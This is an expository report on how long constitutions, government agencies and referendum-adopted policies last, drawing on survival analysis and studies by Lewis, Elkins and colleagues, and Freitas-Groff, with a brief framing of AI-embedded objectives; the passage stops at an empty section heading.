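# How long institutions persist and what overturns them, with implications for objectives built into AI systems

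## What it means for an institution to persist, and how lifespans are measured

Institutional persistence is the tendency of rules and organisations to stay in place, or to keep having effects, long after the conditions that produced them have changed. Political scientists study it in constitutions, government agencies and statutes. Economic historians study it in colonial labour systems and inherited legal codes, some of which governments abolished centuries ago. Scholars disagree about why institutions last, whether effects lasting centuries are real, and whether institutions mostly end in sudden breaks or through slow alteration. One family of explanations for why they last is path dependence, in which early steps make later steps in the same direction more likely.

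In this report, an institution is a rule, or an organisation that applies rules, that shapes behaviour and outlasts the people who set it up. The civil service is therefore an institution, but a prime minister's circle of advisers is not if it dissolves when she leaves office, even if it has great influence.

### Form, function and effect

An institution can persist as a form (the named body or legal text), as a function (the task it performs) or as an effect (its consequences, which may continue after it is gone). The three can have very different lifespans, as they did for the US Interstate Commerce Commission.

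Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in February 1887 to protect farmers and other shippers from railroads that charged ruinous rates wherever they had a monopoly. *Abolishing a Federal Agency* (Hogue, 2024), a Congressional Research Service history, follows the commission to the law that closed it in December 1995. As a formal organization, it lasted just under 109 years.

Part of the commission's work continued without a break. The same law created the Surface Transportation Board, made the sitting commissioners its members, kept the commission's existing orders in force and gave the board the core railroad functions. Other duties, such as licensing trucking firms, went to the Department of Transportation. The board still operates. In September 2026 Union Pacific (2026) announced that the board had unanimously refused to dismiss the railroad's application to merge with Norfolk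 Southern. Federal regulation of railroads is therefore in its 140th year. But the lifespan of a function depends on how broadly it is defined. By the 1970s the commission managed the economics of surface transport as a whole, including trucking, and Congress dismantled most of that role in stages from 1976 onwards. The commission had 2,344 employees in 1960 and 608 in 1994; the board's budget for 1998 covered 135 posts. If the function is defined as managing the whole sector, it had largely ended before the commission did.

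One of the commission's effects was on constitutional law. The 1887 act allowed the president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In her dissent in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Justice Sotomayor traced similar protections through a customs board in 1890, the Federal Reserve Board in 1913, the Federal Trade Commission in 1914 and dozens of later agencies. The majority ruled on 29 June 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission's version was unconstitutional, but the Court upheld the Federal Reserve's the same day. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes the legal footing of equivalent clauses at other agencies as precarious. If the 1887 clause was the model for the others, its influence has outlived the commission by three decades and has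 not quite ended.

Form is the easiest of these to count because it leaves dates, but someone still has to decide what qualifies as an ending. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) counted a US agency as terminated if the government had eliminated it along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions had all changed. He similarly left the Social Security Administration off his list of new agencies when it became independent in 1994, because its name stayed the same. He also observed that governments rarely give up a function when they close the agency that performs it. A high termination rate among agencies therefore doesn't mean that the government is giving up many functions.

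### Survival, hazard and median life

The statistics come from survival analysis, which medical researchers apply to patients and engineers to machine parts. Let T be the age at which an institution ends. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that T is greater than t, or, for a large group founded together, the share still in existence at age t. The hazard rate is the chance that an institution ends in a given year, if it has survived until then. The philosopher Toby Ord, Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, sets out how the two are related: survival declines exponentially with the total hazard accumulated so far. When the hazard is a constant k, the formula is simply

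S(t) = e^(−kt)

and the median life, the age by which half the group has ended, is ln 2 divided by k.

Suppose the hazard is 3.65% a year. The median life is 0.693 / 0.0365, or 19 years. The chance of reaching 100 is e^(−3.65), about 2.6%. The mean life is longer than the median, at 27 years, because a few very old institutions pull it up. (These figures treat the hazard as acting continuously. If exactly 3.65% of the survivors ended in each calendar year, the median would be 18.6 years and the chance of reaching a century 2.4%.)

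If institutions face the same risk of ending every year and half of them end within 19 years, about 26 out of 1,000 will last 100 years by luck alone. The existence of some very old institutions is therefore not evidence that they are unusually strong. Under the same constant risk, an institution that has reached 100 has the same even chance of lasting another 19 years as a new one.

Many institutions still exist when the data end, which complicates the arithmetic. This problem is called censoring. Lewis's records stop on 31 December 1997, by which time 251 of his 426 agencies had ended. For the other 175 he knew only a minimum lifespan. (He gives their share as 38%, but his own counts imply 41%.) Leaving out the surviving agencies would bias the estimated lifespan downwards, because the agencies that had ended were disproportionately short-lived. Treating the survivors as if they had all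 ended in 1997 would also bias it downwards.

The remedy is to count each institution only for the years it was observed. The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress ran from 1972 to 1995, contributes 23 agency-years and one ending. An agency founded in 1987 and still open when the records stop contributes about ten agency-years and no ending. Dividing Lewis's 251 endings by his 6,550 agency-years gives a crude hazard of about 3.8% a year. Standard models also assume that every censored case will end eventually, but some agencies may not, and no method quite removes this problem. Lewis tested how much it mattered by supposing the survivors lived another 10, 30, 50 or 100 years. The estimated influence of fixed agency traits shrank but stayed statistically significant.

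### Why a falling hazard need not mean that age strengthens

In some populations the hazard falls as members get older. This can happen even when no member gets stronger with age. Theodore Lowi, a political scientist whom Lewis quotes, held that government agencies become more likely to keep surviving the longer they survive, because their resources favour them. This explanation is intuitive because organisations learn and gain clients who would fight for them.

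The rate at which released prisoners reoffend falls with time since release, and Vaupel and Yashin gave two possible explanations in *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (1985). Ex-prisoners may gradually reform. It could equally be that there are two kinds of ex-prisoner, each with a constant risk, and that the high-risk ones return to prison early and leave the group researchers are following.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 institutions founded at the same time, half are fragile, with a constant hazard of 10% a year, and half are robust, with a constant hazard of 1% a year.

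| Years since founding | Fragile survivors | Robust survivors | Average hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 184 | 452 | 3.6% |
| 20 | 68 | 409 | 2.3% |
| 50 | 3 | 303 | 1.1% |

After 20 years, the fragile institutions, which have an annual hazard of 10%, make up only 14% of those left. The other 86% have a hazard of 1%, so the average hazard is about 2.3%. The average has fallen by more than half, even though each surviving institution is exactly as likely to end in the next year as it was at its founding.

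Ord extends the argument to a case where each thing has a constant hazard, but an observer knows only that it lies between zero and some maximum, with every value equally likely. Averaged over that uncertainty, the hazard at age t approaches 1/t, and something that has lasted t years has roughly an even chance of lasting t more. This is one version of the Lindy effect, the statistical tendency for things with longer pasts to have longer futures. A weaker version holds even if each thing is wearing out, provided that its hazard rises no faster than a power of its age. The effect disappears if the hazard rises exponentially, as human mortality does in later life. It also fades if no hazard can be lower than some fixed floor, which is why the average in the table never drops below 1%.

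Ord calls the gain in robustness from survival evidential when survival reveals that an institution was durable all along, and causal when the years themselves have made it more durable. The difference hardly matters for forecasting, because age is informative either way, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to change the outcome. If selection explains the whole decline in hazard with age, protecting a fragile institution for its first 20 years will not make it robust. Researchers can partly separate the two explanations by comparing institutions that were alike at birth, such as agencies created by statute rather than by executive order. If the hazard still falls with age within such a group, strengthening becomes more plausible, although unmeasured differences could still be responsible.

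### Survivorship bias

The choice of cases can also introduce survivorship bias, which arises when a sample contains only, or mainly, institutions that lasted. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study, the best-known early count of US agencies, compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973 and found very few deaths. As Lewis pointed out, an agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1950 appears in neither year. Agencies that had closed by 1923 are also missing. Both omissions remove short-lived agencies from the sample, which makes agencies look more durable than they are.

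Lewis suspected that early agencies seem so durable partly because people remember those that still exist, while few remember the Grain Futures Administration or the US Shipping Board. To avoid this bias, a study has to start from a list of everything founded in a period, including failures, and follow each case forward.

### Still there, or there anyway

A complete list with accurate dates would show whether a rule still exists, but not whether it would exist had history gone differently. Federal railroad regulation has run without a break since 1887, but some federal regulator would probably have emerged even without that year's act. Members of Congress had been introducing railroad bills since 1868, Britain and several American states had been developing similar commissions, and in 1886 the Supreme Court had barred the states from regulating interstate rates, as Hogue recounts. Much of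 what looks like the persistence of an institution may therefore be the persistence of the problem it was created to address. The same doubt applies to the removal clause. Similar clauses followed after 1887, but their drafters might have written them even without the earlier example.

Economic historians and political scientists generally use "historical persistence" to refer to causal effects. A review of recent quantitative work, outlined in Broadstreet's *The Persistence of Historical Persistence*, defines these as effects that operate over a decade or more and explain why political, economic or social outcomes differ from place to place. The reviewers concede that the ten-year threshold is fairly arbitrary. About half the causal arguments they collected concern effects over decades, and 47% concern effects over centuries. In *Historical Persistence*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2022)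 regard the main open question as when such effects occur.

Establishing an effect of this kind is hard because nobody can observe the same place with and without the institution. Researchers can compare places that had it with places that did not and adjust for other differences, but choosing which differences to adjust for involves a trade-off. If they leave out one that existed beforehand, such as soil quality, they may credit the institution with the effects of better soil. If they adjust for something the institution itself brought about, such as the level of schooling a century later, they subtract part of the effect they want to measure. Two research designs can get around this problem, but each has drawbacks.

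Regression discontinuity compares cases just on either side of a threshold or border, which are alike except for the treatment. Two villages a few kilometres apart may share a climate and a language, though only one was subject to forced labour because an old administrative border ran between them. If incomes today change sharply at that border, the labour system is the most likely cause. The inference fails if something else also changes there, or if people moved across the border to escape forced labour. The result holds for places near the border, which may differ from those farther away.

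An instrumental variable affects the outcome only through the cause under study, so researchers use it to isolate that cause's effect. For example, a colonial government might have drawn lots to decide which districts would get a court first. If the winning districts were 40 percentage points more likely to have a court, and their incomes are now 2% higher on average, the implied effect of a court is 2% divided by 0.4, or 5%. Such lotteries are rare, so researchers look for accidents of geography or disease that resemble one. Distance from a harbour might predict where courts went, but harbours also bring trade, so the estimate would mix the effects of courts and trade. Data alone can rarely confirm that an instrument has no other route to the outcome.

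### AI-embedded objectives

An AI-embedded objective is a goal or proxy measure that an institution pursues through an AI or automated system while humans formally remain in charge. For example, a benefits office might use a computed fraud score to decide which claimants to investigate. Its managers can switch the score off at any time, but until they do, the score determines how investigators spend their time. The question for the evidence on human-run institutions is whether such an objective would last longer than one that staff carry out by hand, and which of the system, the task or the consequences would last.

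## How long constitutions and government agencies last

Written constitutions and government agencies often end within two decades, despite their reputation for permanence. About half of each do so, according to researchers who list everything founded in a period and follow it forward. These shares depend partly on where the researchers draw the line between changing an institution and ending it.

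### A census of constitutions

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, tried to identify every constitution of every independent state except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006. They counted a document as a constitution if the country called it a constitution or basic law, if its text placed it above ordinary law, or if it established or suspended a legislature or executive. About 90% of the documents met the first test. They measured a constitution's lifespan from when it came into force until another replaced it or the government formally suspended it.

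Of the 792 constitutional systems in the census, governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82 (all of which they later replaced), and 192 were still in force. About 7% lasted less than two years, half had ended by the age of 18, and 19% lasted at least 50 years. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844, the most of any country, while Sweden kept one for 165 years before replacing it in 1974. Constitutions lasted an average of 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa.

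Constitutions have also become shorter-lived. They lasted an average of 21 years up to the First World War and 12 years afterwards. Some of that fall could reflect where and when countries wrote the later ones. But after Elkins and colleagues adjusted for wars, coups, wealth and the content of the text, constitutions adopted since 1945 still had a 72% higher hazard of ending than those from before 1919.

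An early draft with the same title (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2006) gave different averages, with a mean life of 14.9 years and a median of only eight across 736 constitutions. The 2007 list is longer and includes constitutions that a government had reinstated, but these additions could hardly have raised the median from eight to 18. The difference more likely arises because a simple median counts constitutions still in force as if they had already ended, while a survival curve does not. The 2007 paper's mean of 17 years also looks like a simple average, because a curve that leaves half the constitutions in force at 18 years and a fifth at 50 implies a mean well above 20. Other writers often quote a typical life of 19 years, which is close to the median of 18 on this curve and is also the period after which Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire.

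In the 2007 data, a constitution's risk of ending in a given year peaks at around ten years of age and again at around 35. It starts to look low only towards 50, when few constitutions remain to measure. Elkins and colleagues nevertheless judged that a falling risk best described the overall pattern, and built their main statistical model on that assumption. A model without it gave nearly the same results.

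### How much changes when a constitution is replaced

The census treats a change as an amendment if politicians follow the existing constitution's amending procedure, and as a replacement if they do not. This classification can understate or overstate how much changed. South Korea has overhauled its whole constitution several times by formal amendment, while Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution.

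To see how much usually changes, Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features. A replacement correlates with its predecessor at 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect match, while a text after a year of amendment correlates with the earlier version at 0.98. Replacement is a much larger change than amendment, but it rarely starts from nothing. It is unclear how much of the 0.53 comes from copying the old text, because most constitutions share some features and even texts from unrelated countries would correlate to some degree.

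Small amendments could in principle change a constitution as much as replacing it would. If the text after each year of amendment had a correlation of 0.98 with the text before it, and the changes were independent, about 31 such years would lower the correlation with the original to 0.53. The census records 1,677 amendments to 792 constitutions, or roughly two each, so few can have changed that much. Those that did were probably among the easiest to amend.

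### Why an executive would break, amend or replace a constitution

In Elkins and colleagues' model, most constitutions end because a president or other chief executive wants more power than the constitution allows. The process usually starts with a shock, such as a war or an economic crisis, that makes the existing limits harder to obey. It can also start without a shock, if the rules no longer suit the country.

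The executive first decides whether to exceed the limits. If she does, she can either change what the constitution permits, by amending it or getting a court to interpret it in her favour, or bypass it, by replacing or suspending it. Other politicians and citizens then decide whether to acquiesce or punish her, and she considers their likely reaction when making her choices.

Presidents facing term limits have variously replaced the constitution, had it amended, or complied. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia obtained amendments that let them run again, and their constitutions stayed in force. Mexico's 1917 constitution has kept its one-term limit, and no president has successfully evaded it.

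The main weakness of any constitution is that no outside authority enforces it. Citizens would do best if they all resisted a violation together, but anyone who resists alone suffers for it and achieves nothing, so the safe choice for each is to give in. A written text can help by defining what counts as a violation. If people know the rule and expect others to defend it, resistance becomes less risky. The model therefore predicts that constitutions will last longer when the public helped make them, because more people will know the rules and regard them as their own.

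An executive who has already decided to exceed her powers is less likely to discard a constitution that she can amend. But an easy amendment procedure may also tempt her to exceed her powers in the first place. The model predicts that constitutions that are easier to amend will last longer, but it does not predict whether their limits on executive power will too.

### What lengthens or shortens a constitution's life

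Elkins and colleagues tested these predictions on 12,454 country-years. The table gives their estimates from the model that includes both features of the constitution and shocks. The two rows on regime change use a democracy score that runs from 0 to 20.

| Circumstance | Estimated change in the hazard |
|---|---|
| Coup in the current year or the previous two | +121% |
| Defeat in war | +52% |
| Each new constitution in a neighbouring country in the past five years | +12% |
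| Each point of movement towards autocracy | +9% |
| Each point of movement towards democracy | +2% (not statistically significant) |
| Change of chief executive | −17% (significant only at the 10% level) |
| A court with the power of constitutional review | −43% |

The estimate for war is less secure than it looks, since it falls to 23% and loses statistical significance in a model that contains only shocks. The estimate for coups also calls for caution, because people who seize power often suspend the constitution in the process. A coup may therefore be how a constitution ends rather than a separate cause.

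A change of regime usually leaves the constitution in place at first. Countries adopt a new constitution during the transition or within the three years after it in about half of transitions to democracy and a third of transitions to authoritarian rule. About half of all replacements happen outside these periods. Chile still has the constitution that General Pinochet's government introduced in 1980, although elected governments have amended it heavily.

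Among a constitution's design features, its amendment procedure had the largest estimated effect on how long it lasted. Elkins and colleagues estimated how likely an amendment would be in a given year under each constitution's procedure if the country were average in every other respect. They did not rely on how often each constitution had actually been amended, because the same political turmoil might cause both amendments and replacements. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. If the risk were the same every year, these figures would correspond to annual hazard rates of 0.7% and 4.1%.

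Part of that gap follows from the definitions. A constitution counts as surviving if a president removes her term limit by amendment, but as ended if she removes it by issuing a new text. The correlation of 0.98 suggests that most amendments do not amount to replacements, so the definitions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. But countries also choose their own amendment rules, and those that expect orderly politics may choose easier ones. The finding is good evidence that flexible texts last longer, but weaker evidence that making a text more flexible would extend its life. It provides little evidence about whether the limits on power last.

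The evidence on public participation is even weaker. In democracies, constitutions approved by referendum or by an elected convention tend to last longer. In the most autocratic countries, such approval is associated with a hazard about 41% higher, perhaps because a dictator's referendum does little to persuade people. The difference between the two settings is significant only at the 10% level. The researchers had no direct measure of who took part in drafting, so they looked at whether countries wrote their constitutions while becoming more democratic or under foreign occupation. The former lasted slightly longer, but the latter did no worse than others.

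Longer constitutions lasted slightly longer than shorter ones. This contradicted the prediction that detailed constitutions would be brittle because an executive might later want to break any of their specific promises.

### Kaufman's agencies and Lewis's

Early research on government agencies found them very durable. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman reported that 148 of the 175 US federal agencies he studied from 1923 still existed in 1973. Only 27, or 15%, had ended. Later summaries often use a different total. Lewis, for example, compares the 27 endings with 421 agencies, which gives 6%. That total adds the 27 to the 394 agencies that existed in 1973, most of which were founded after 1923 and so had less than 50 years in which to end.

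Lewis studied agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and reached the opposite conclusion. He counted 426 agencies, of which 251 had ended. That is 59%, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reported, although his own article prints 62%. Kaufman's figures imply that an agency has about a 0.34% chance of ending each year. Lewis's imply 3.8%, about eleven times as much. At Lewis's rate, half of all agencies would end within 18 years, the same as for constitutions.

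Most of this disagreement probably comes from the samples. Kaufman missed short-lived agencies, and the ones he started with had already lasted until 1923, some for more than a century. He was therefore measuring how much longer surviving agencies lasted, while Lewis followed agencies from their creation. Kaufman also included only agencies inside the executive departments, which some later work suggests are less likely to be abolished than independent ones. Lewis also notes that early agencies were more likely to be created by statute. In his data, agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

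Estimates of how long agencies last also depend on what counts as an ending. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, reviewed 12 studies and found a wide range of definitions. Some studies count an agency as ended only if the government disbands it, while others also count a merger or a change of name. When the Dutch government renamed its air traffic authority in 1998 to reflect a more international role, the organisation carried on, but a strict count of political interventions would record one agency ending and another beginning.

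Kuipers and colleagues traced these choices to the questions researchers were asking. Researchers who study how politicians control the bureaucracy tend to count most reorganisations as endings, because each is a political act, while those who study how organisations adapt tend to count the same events as survival. The first approach will therefore find more endings, and more that look political.

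Two British studies fall near the inclusive end of this range. *The Politics of Agency Death* (James and colleagues, 2015) covers executive agencies, which deliver services on behalf of UK ministers, from 1989 to 2012. It counts an agency as ended when its governance structure (the formal roles of its managers and the arrangements for holding them to account) ended. *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) covers bodies meant to be more independent of ministers, such as the energy and water regulators, and counts renamings as endings.

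| Study | Agencies | Period | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 in US executive departments, all existing in 1923 | 1923–1973 | 15% |
| Lewis | 426 US agencies, followed from creation | 1946–1997 | 59% |
| Greasley and Hanretty | 723 UK arm's-length bodies | 1985–2008 | 58% |
| James and colleagues | 153 UK executive agencies | 1989–2012 | 71% |

Dividing each share by the length of the study does not make the results comparable. Kuipers and colleagues get 1.2% a year for Lewis's agencies this way, a third of the hazard calculated from his agency-years. Their method counts every agency as at risk for the full 51 years, when many had existed for only a few.

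### New governments and old agencies

Lewis attributes most of the endings to politics. The coalition that creates an agency protects it, and the opponents who failed to stop it try again when they gain power. He found that an agency's risk of being closed was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president who was in office when it was created. When one party held both Congress and the presidency, the risk was about twice as high as under divided government, presumably because an agency's defenders had fewer places to block its closure. A change of majority in the House of Representatives made little difference on its own.

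Agencies were at greatest risk when one party had unified control at their creation and the other party later had it. Lewis estimated that this combination raised the hazard of termination by 236%. Under those conditions an agency was about 20% less likely to survive ten years, and 25% less likely to survive 30. War also raised the hazard to about two and a half times its peacetime level, as presidents reorganised the government to fight.

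A British prime minister with a parliamentary majority faces fewer obstacles than an American president, which should make British agencies more exposed to changes of government. James and colleagues found that ministers did tend to end agencies that their predecessors had created, especially those that attracted heavy media attention. Missing performance targets did not raise an agency's risk of being ended, and new agencies performed no better than the ones they replaced. Agencies that relied less on the government's budget had some protection.

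Greasley and Hanretty found that agencies were more likely to end under right-wing governments and when public debt was high, but they found no added risk when the party that had created an agency left office. The two results are compatible because a minister can want to replace her predecessor's agencies even when both belong to the same party, and ministers change much more often than governments. The two studies also covered different agencies. Governments set up independent regulators partly to convince investors that the rules will not change with each election, and closing a regulator would make that promise less credible. Regulatory bodies were less likely than others to end in any given year.

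Evidence is mixed on whether insulating an agency from politicians helps it survive. Lewis found that insulation from the president helped. A study of agencies from the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's reform programme of the 1930s, found that insulation hurt their chances of survival for the first six years and improved them later. Among the 12 studies that Kuipers and colleagues reviewed, survival was more consistently associated with a basis in law, a regulatory function and old age, although not every study that tested these factors found an effect.

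### When agencies are most at risk

Older agencies could be more likely to survive because agencies gain supporters over time. For this reason, Anthony Downs, an economist who wrote an influential 1967 book on bureaucracy, expected an agency's risk of ending to be highest at the start and to fall after that. Theories of agency design suggest the reverse. If politicians build safeguards into a new agency, it should be safest while they are still in power and become more exposed as they leave.

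Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed that the risk should rise and then fall. In their model a politician does not know whether a new agency is competent and loyal, and learns only from its occasional failures. Let Z(t) be the total cost of those failures by age t, and let λ be the cost that an average agency runs up each year. The politician keeps track of the difference,

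S(t) = Z(t) − λt

and closes the agency when S(t) first reaches a fixed threshold. Closing an agency costs money and is hard to reverse, so the threshold is well above zero and a single small failure is rarely enough. For a bad agency S(t) tends to rise, for a good one it tends to fall, and for an average one it has no trend.

Few agencies reach the threshold early, because failures take time to accumulate. The hazard rises as the bad agencies begin to cross the threshold. It falls once many of them have gone, because those that remain are mostly good agencies moving further from the threshold, some of which will never reach it. The later decline is therefore partly a selection effect of the kind Vaupel and Yashin described for released prisoners.

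Using 395 of Lewis's agencies, Carpenter and Lewis found that a risk that rises and then falls fits the data better than one that only rises or only falls, and they rejected both alternatives. In their abstract they put the peak at five years after an agency begins work, but in their conclusion they put it at 12. Their most flexible model estimates a separate risk for each year of age and cannot distinguish a peak at two years from one at five. In that model the rise between the first year and the fifth is significant only at about the 10% level, but the risk at five is clearly higher than at nine, ten, 13 or 14. The risk therefore seems to be greatest somewhere in the first dozen years, and probably in the first six.

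The same pattern could also arise if an agency's original supporters lose power after a few years, before it has had time to find new ones. Carpenter and Lewis adjusted for changes of party control and the peak remained, which counts against a simple version of this account. But they conceded that a version in which agencies gradually build new alliances would make the same predictions as their own explanation.

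The model also predicted that governments short of money would close fewer agencies, because severance pay, disruption and concessions to an agency's supporters come before any savings. Carpenter and Lewis found that a larger budget deficit was associated with a lower risk of closure in the United States, while Greasley and Hanretty found the opposite for debt in Britain. The savings may never arrive, since the US federal government usually passes a closed agency's commitments to another agency.

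### The closure of USAID

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) was a partial exception, because in 2025 the government gave up much of the work along with the agency. President Kennedy created USAID in 1961 to run American foreign aid, and a 1998 law recognised it as an agency within the executive branch. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most foreign aid, and it soon put most of USAID's staff on leave. On 10 March Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government was cancelling 83% of USAID's programmes, some 5,200 contracts, and that the State Department would administer the roughly 1,000 that remained. USAID stopped providing foreign assistance on 1 July.

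Congress had not repealed the 1998 law by July 2025, so anyone counting only legal abolitions would have recorded USAID as surviving, though it had almost no staff and no programmes. Under Lewis's definition it had ended, because its remaining work had a new name, a new location and a much narrower function. The State Department took over that work, as another body usually does when an agency closes, but other programmes were cancelled.

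The political conditions were those that Lewis found most dangerous. Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress in 1961, when USAID was created, and Republicans held all three in 2025. But USAID had survived unified Republican control from 2003 to 2006 and again in 2017 and 2018. It was also 63 years old and had a basis in statute, both of which usually go with a low risk of closure. Some low-risk agencies still close, so a single case does not overturn the averages, but this one shows that an administration can stop an agency's work without first changing the law that established it.

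The administration's budget request for 2026 proposed eliminating three other agencies, the National Endowment for the Arts, the National Endowment for the Humanities and the Institute of Museum and Library Services. Congress, though controlled by the president's own party, continued to fund all three in its 2026 spending laws.

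## How long laws and policies last once adopted

Researchers who study how long constitutions and agencies last follow only the ones that governments set up, so they rarely know what would have happened if the original decision had gone the other way. This is easier to study for laws and policies, because referendum records list the proposals that lost as well as those that won.

A single court decision can keep two neighbouring states' tax systems different for generations. Oregon adopted a personal income tax in 1930. *How Two State Tax Systems Have (and Haven't) Shaped Metro Portland* (Goodman, 2012) recounts that Washington's voters overwhelmingly approved one in 1932, but the state's Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four and the legislature turned to a sales tax. If one judge in the majority had voted the other way, the income tax might have survived. Washington then went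 without one for more than 90 years, according to *$10 Million Fight Brewing Over Proposal to Stop Income Tax on Washington Millionaires* (Bramwell, 2026).

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff used these two states as his example when he asked whether policy choices usually have such long effects. His 2023 Stanford University paper covers more than 800 state policies put to close referendums since 1900. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* reprints the paper's abstract.

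### Why narrow votes isolate the effect of adoption

Comparing all adopted policies with all rejected ones would exaggerate the effect of adoption. Popular policies are more likely to win a vote, to become law later if they lose, and to escape repeal if they win. They would therefore be in force more often decades later even if the vote made no lasting difference.

Freitas-Groff used regression discontinuity to compare referendums that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. He included those whose result fell within 2.5 percentage points of the share of the vote needed to pass, which was usually 50%. A proposal with 50.2% of the vote is about as popular as one with 49.8%, and bad weather on polling day could have reversed either result, but only the first becomes law. If the two groups are otherwise alike, any later difference between them comes from adoption.

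The effect of adoption after t years is then

E(t) = P(in force at t, if narrowly passed) − P(in force at t, if narrowly failed)

Just after the vote, E(t) is close to 100 percentage points. It shrinks when supporters of a rejected policy get it adopted later, or when opponents of an adopted policy get it repealed. If E(t) reached zero, the original result would no longer affect whether the policy was in force.

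A particular danger with votes is that campaigners manipulate the count so that a measure just passes. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, applied the same method to American towns voting on money for land preservation. They checked for manipulation and for other differences between towns that narrowly passed a measure and towns that narrowly rejected one. The two groups were similar in income, education and other census characteristics, and results did not bunch just above the threshold, as they would have if someone had manipulated close votes. Gill and colleagues also tried a conventional comparison of towns that passed and failed measures, and its estimates differed from those from the close votes by a factor of about ten.

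### A century after the vote

A hundred years after the vote, just under 80% of the narrowly passed policies were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrowly failed ones. So of every 100 policies that narrowly passed, about 40 would probably have been in force a century later even if they had failed, and about 40 more were in force because they had passed.

Most of the catching up happened in the first few decades. Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of the effect at about 50 years. If it had kept halving every 50 years, only 25 points would have remained after a century. More than that did, so the decline must have slowed. He expects the effect after 200 years to be well above the 16 points that would remain if it shrank by the same proportion in the second century as in the first. Selection could explain the slowdown, if the results easiest to reverse get reversed early.

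Within five years, towns where a land preservation measure had narrowly failed held on average 0.47 more such referendums than towns where one had narrowly passed, and approved 0.28 more. Gill and colleagues take this to mean that over a quarter of the towns where a measure failed later passed one, though that share is approximate because a town can approve several measures. The towns where the first measure failed still never caught up in total funding.

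Adopted policies also seem to last much longer than agencies. Losing 20% of policies in a century corresponds to a constant hazard of about 0.2% a year, compared with 3.8% for Lewis's agencies. Part of the gap arises because Freitas-Groff counted a policy as in force if some version of it was. His figures for a full century also depend on referendums held by about 1923, the only ones that could have been followed for 100 years when he wrote the paper. Policies adopted in the 1990s may not prove as durable.

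The 40-point gap is the effect of an existing proposal narrowly passing instead of narrowly failing. Many losing campaigners try again and some of them win, which narrows the gap, so a successful campaign on an issue that nobody else would take up probably has a larger effect. Suppose adoption would raise the chance of having a policy by 60 points if nobody ever made a second attempt. If a third of the losers then won a later vote, the measured gap would be only 40 points. Freitas-Groff's own adjustment for repeated attempts gives an effect of around 60 points, and the adjusted estimate in a later version of the paper is also about 50% higher than the unadjusted one. The adjustment assumes that passing a policy has the same effect on the first attempt as on any later one, which he considers a strong assumption.

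These estimates matter to charities that fund policy campaigns, which have typically assumed that a victory produces about five extra years of the policy. Freitas-Groff thinks the average is probably at least 100. One objection is that the charities chose a short period deliberately, to allow for benefits that fade or that another policy would have delivered. He accepts that the period and the yearly benefit should be set together, but still thinks 50 to 100 years would be more reasonable than five or ten.

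### Why results stick

Freitas-Groff's explanation is that attention to an issue falls after the vote. His model is game-theoretic and based on political interest that varies over time (Stanford IRiSS, *Zach Freitas-Groff*). Changing a policy takes effort, because someone has to draft a proposal, raise money and persuade voters or legislators to consider it. People make that effort only when they care enough about the issue.

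A question usually reaches a referendum only when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then tends to fall back to its normal level, just as an unusually hot day is usually followed by a cooler one. Opponents of a policy that passed may still dislike it but not enough to campaign for its repeal, and supporters of one that failed may still want it but do nothing. So an adopted policy can stay in force, and a rejected one can stay off the books, even if most voters would now prefer the opposite.

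If this is right, results should be easier to reverse on issues that people care about even when no vote is approaching. Freitas-Groff found some support for this. The effect of adoption was modestly less persistent for policies that had received more news coverage before the election cycle, and for those that directly affected more people. He found little sign that persistence varied with states' requirements for getting a measure onto the ballot, which makes it less likely that formal obstacles are the main cause.

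Policies might instead last because they create their own support. A new benefit gives its recipients a reason to defend it, and voters may come to like a rule once they have lived with it. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that adoption changed people's minds or that policies built up support over time. He found slight signs that adopting a policy led to further steps in the same direction or to a backlash, but he looked only for changes to the same policy. If a ban on battery cages for hens made voters more willing to accept other animal welfare laws, his data would not show it.

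The persistence of policies does not seem to come entirely from trivial laws that nobody bothers to repeal. Freitas-Groff rated each policy's impact on a five-point scale and collected official forecasts of how much money it would cost or raise. Neither measure predicted how persistent the policy's effect would be. Excluding policies that had arguably become obsolete from the analysis made the estimated effect larger, because legislatures often repeal obsolete laws. But the number of people a policy affects is also a measure of its importance, and policies that affected more people were less persistent, so importance may play some part.

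Freitas-Groff concludes that many policies are in place, or absent, for reasons unrelated to what the electorate now wants. The size of the effect supports this, since two groups of states with similar voters had different policies for a century. It is less clear how much harm this does. Voters were almost evenly divided on these proposals, so either outcome would have disappointed about half of them at the time. The harm becomes large only if opinion later moves decisively to one side and the policy does not follow. The conclusion also depends on rejecting the first rival explanation, that adopting a policy changed what voters wanted. If it did, each group of states could have the policies that suit its voters.

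### Where the original result matters less

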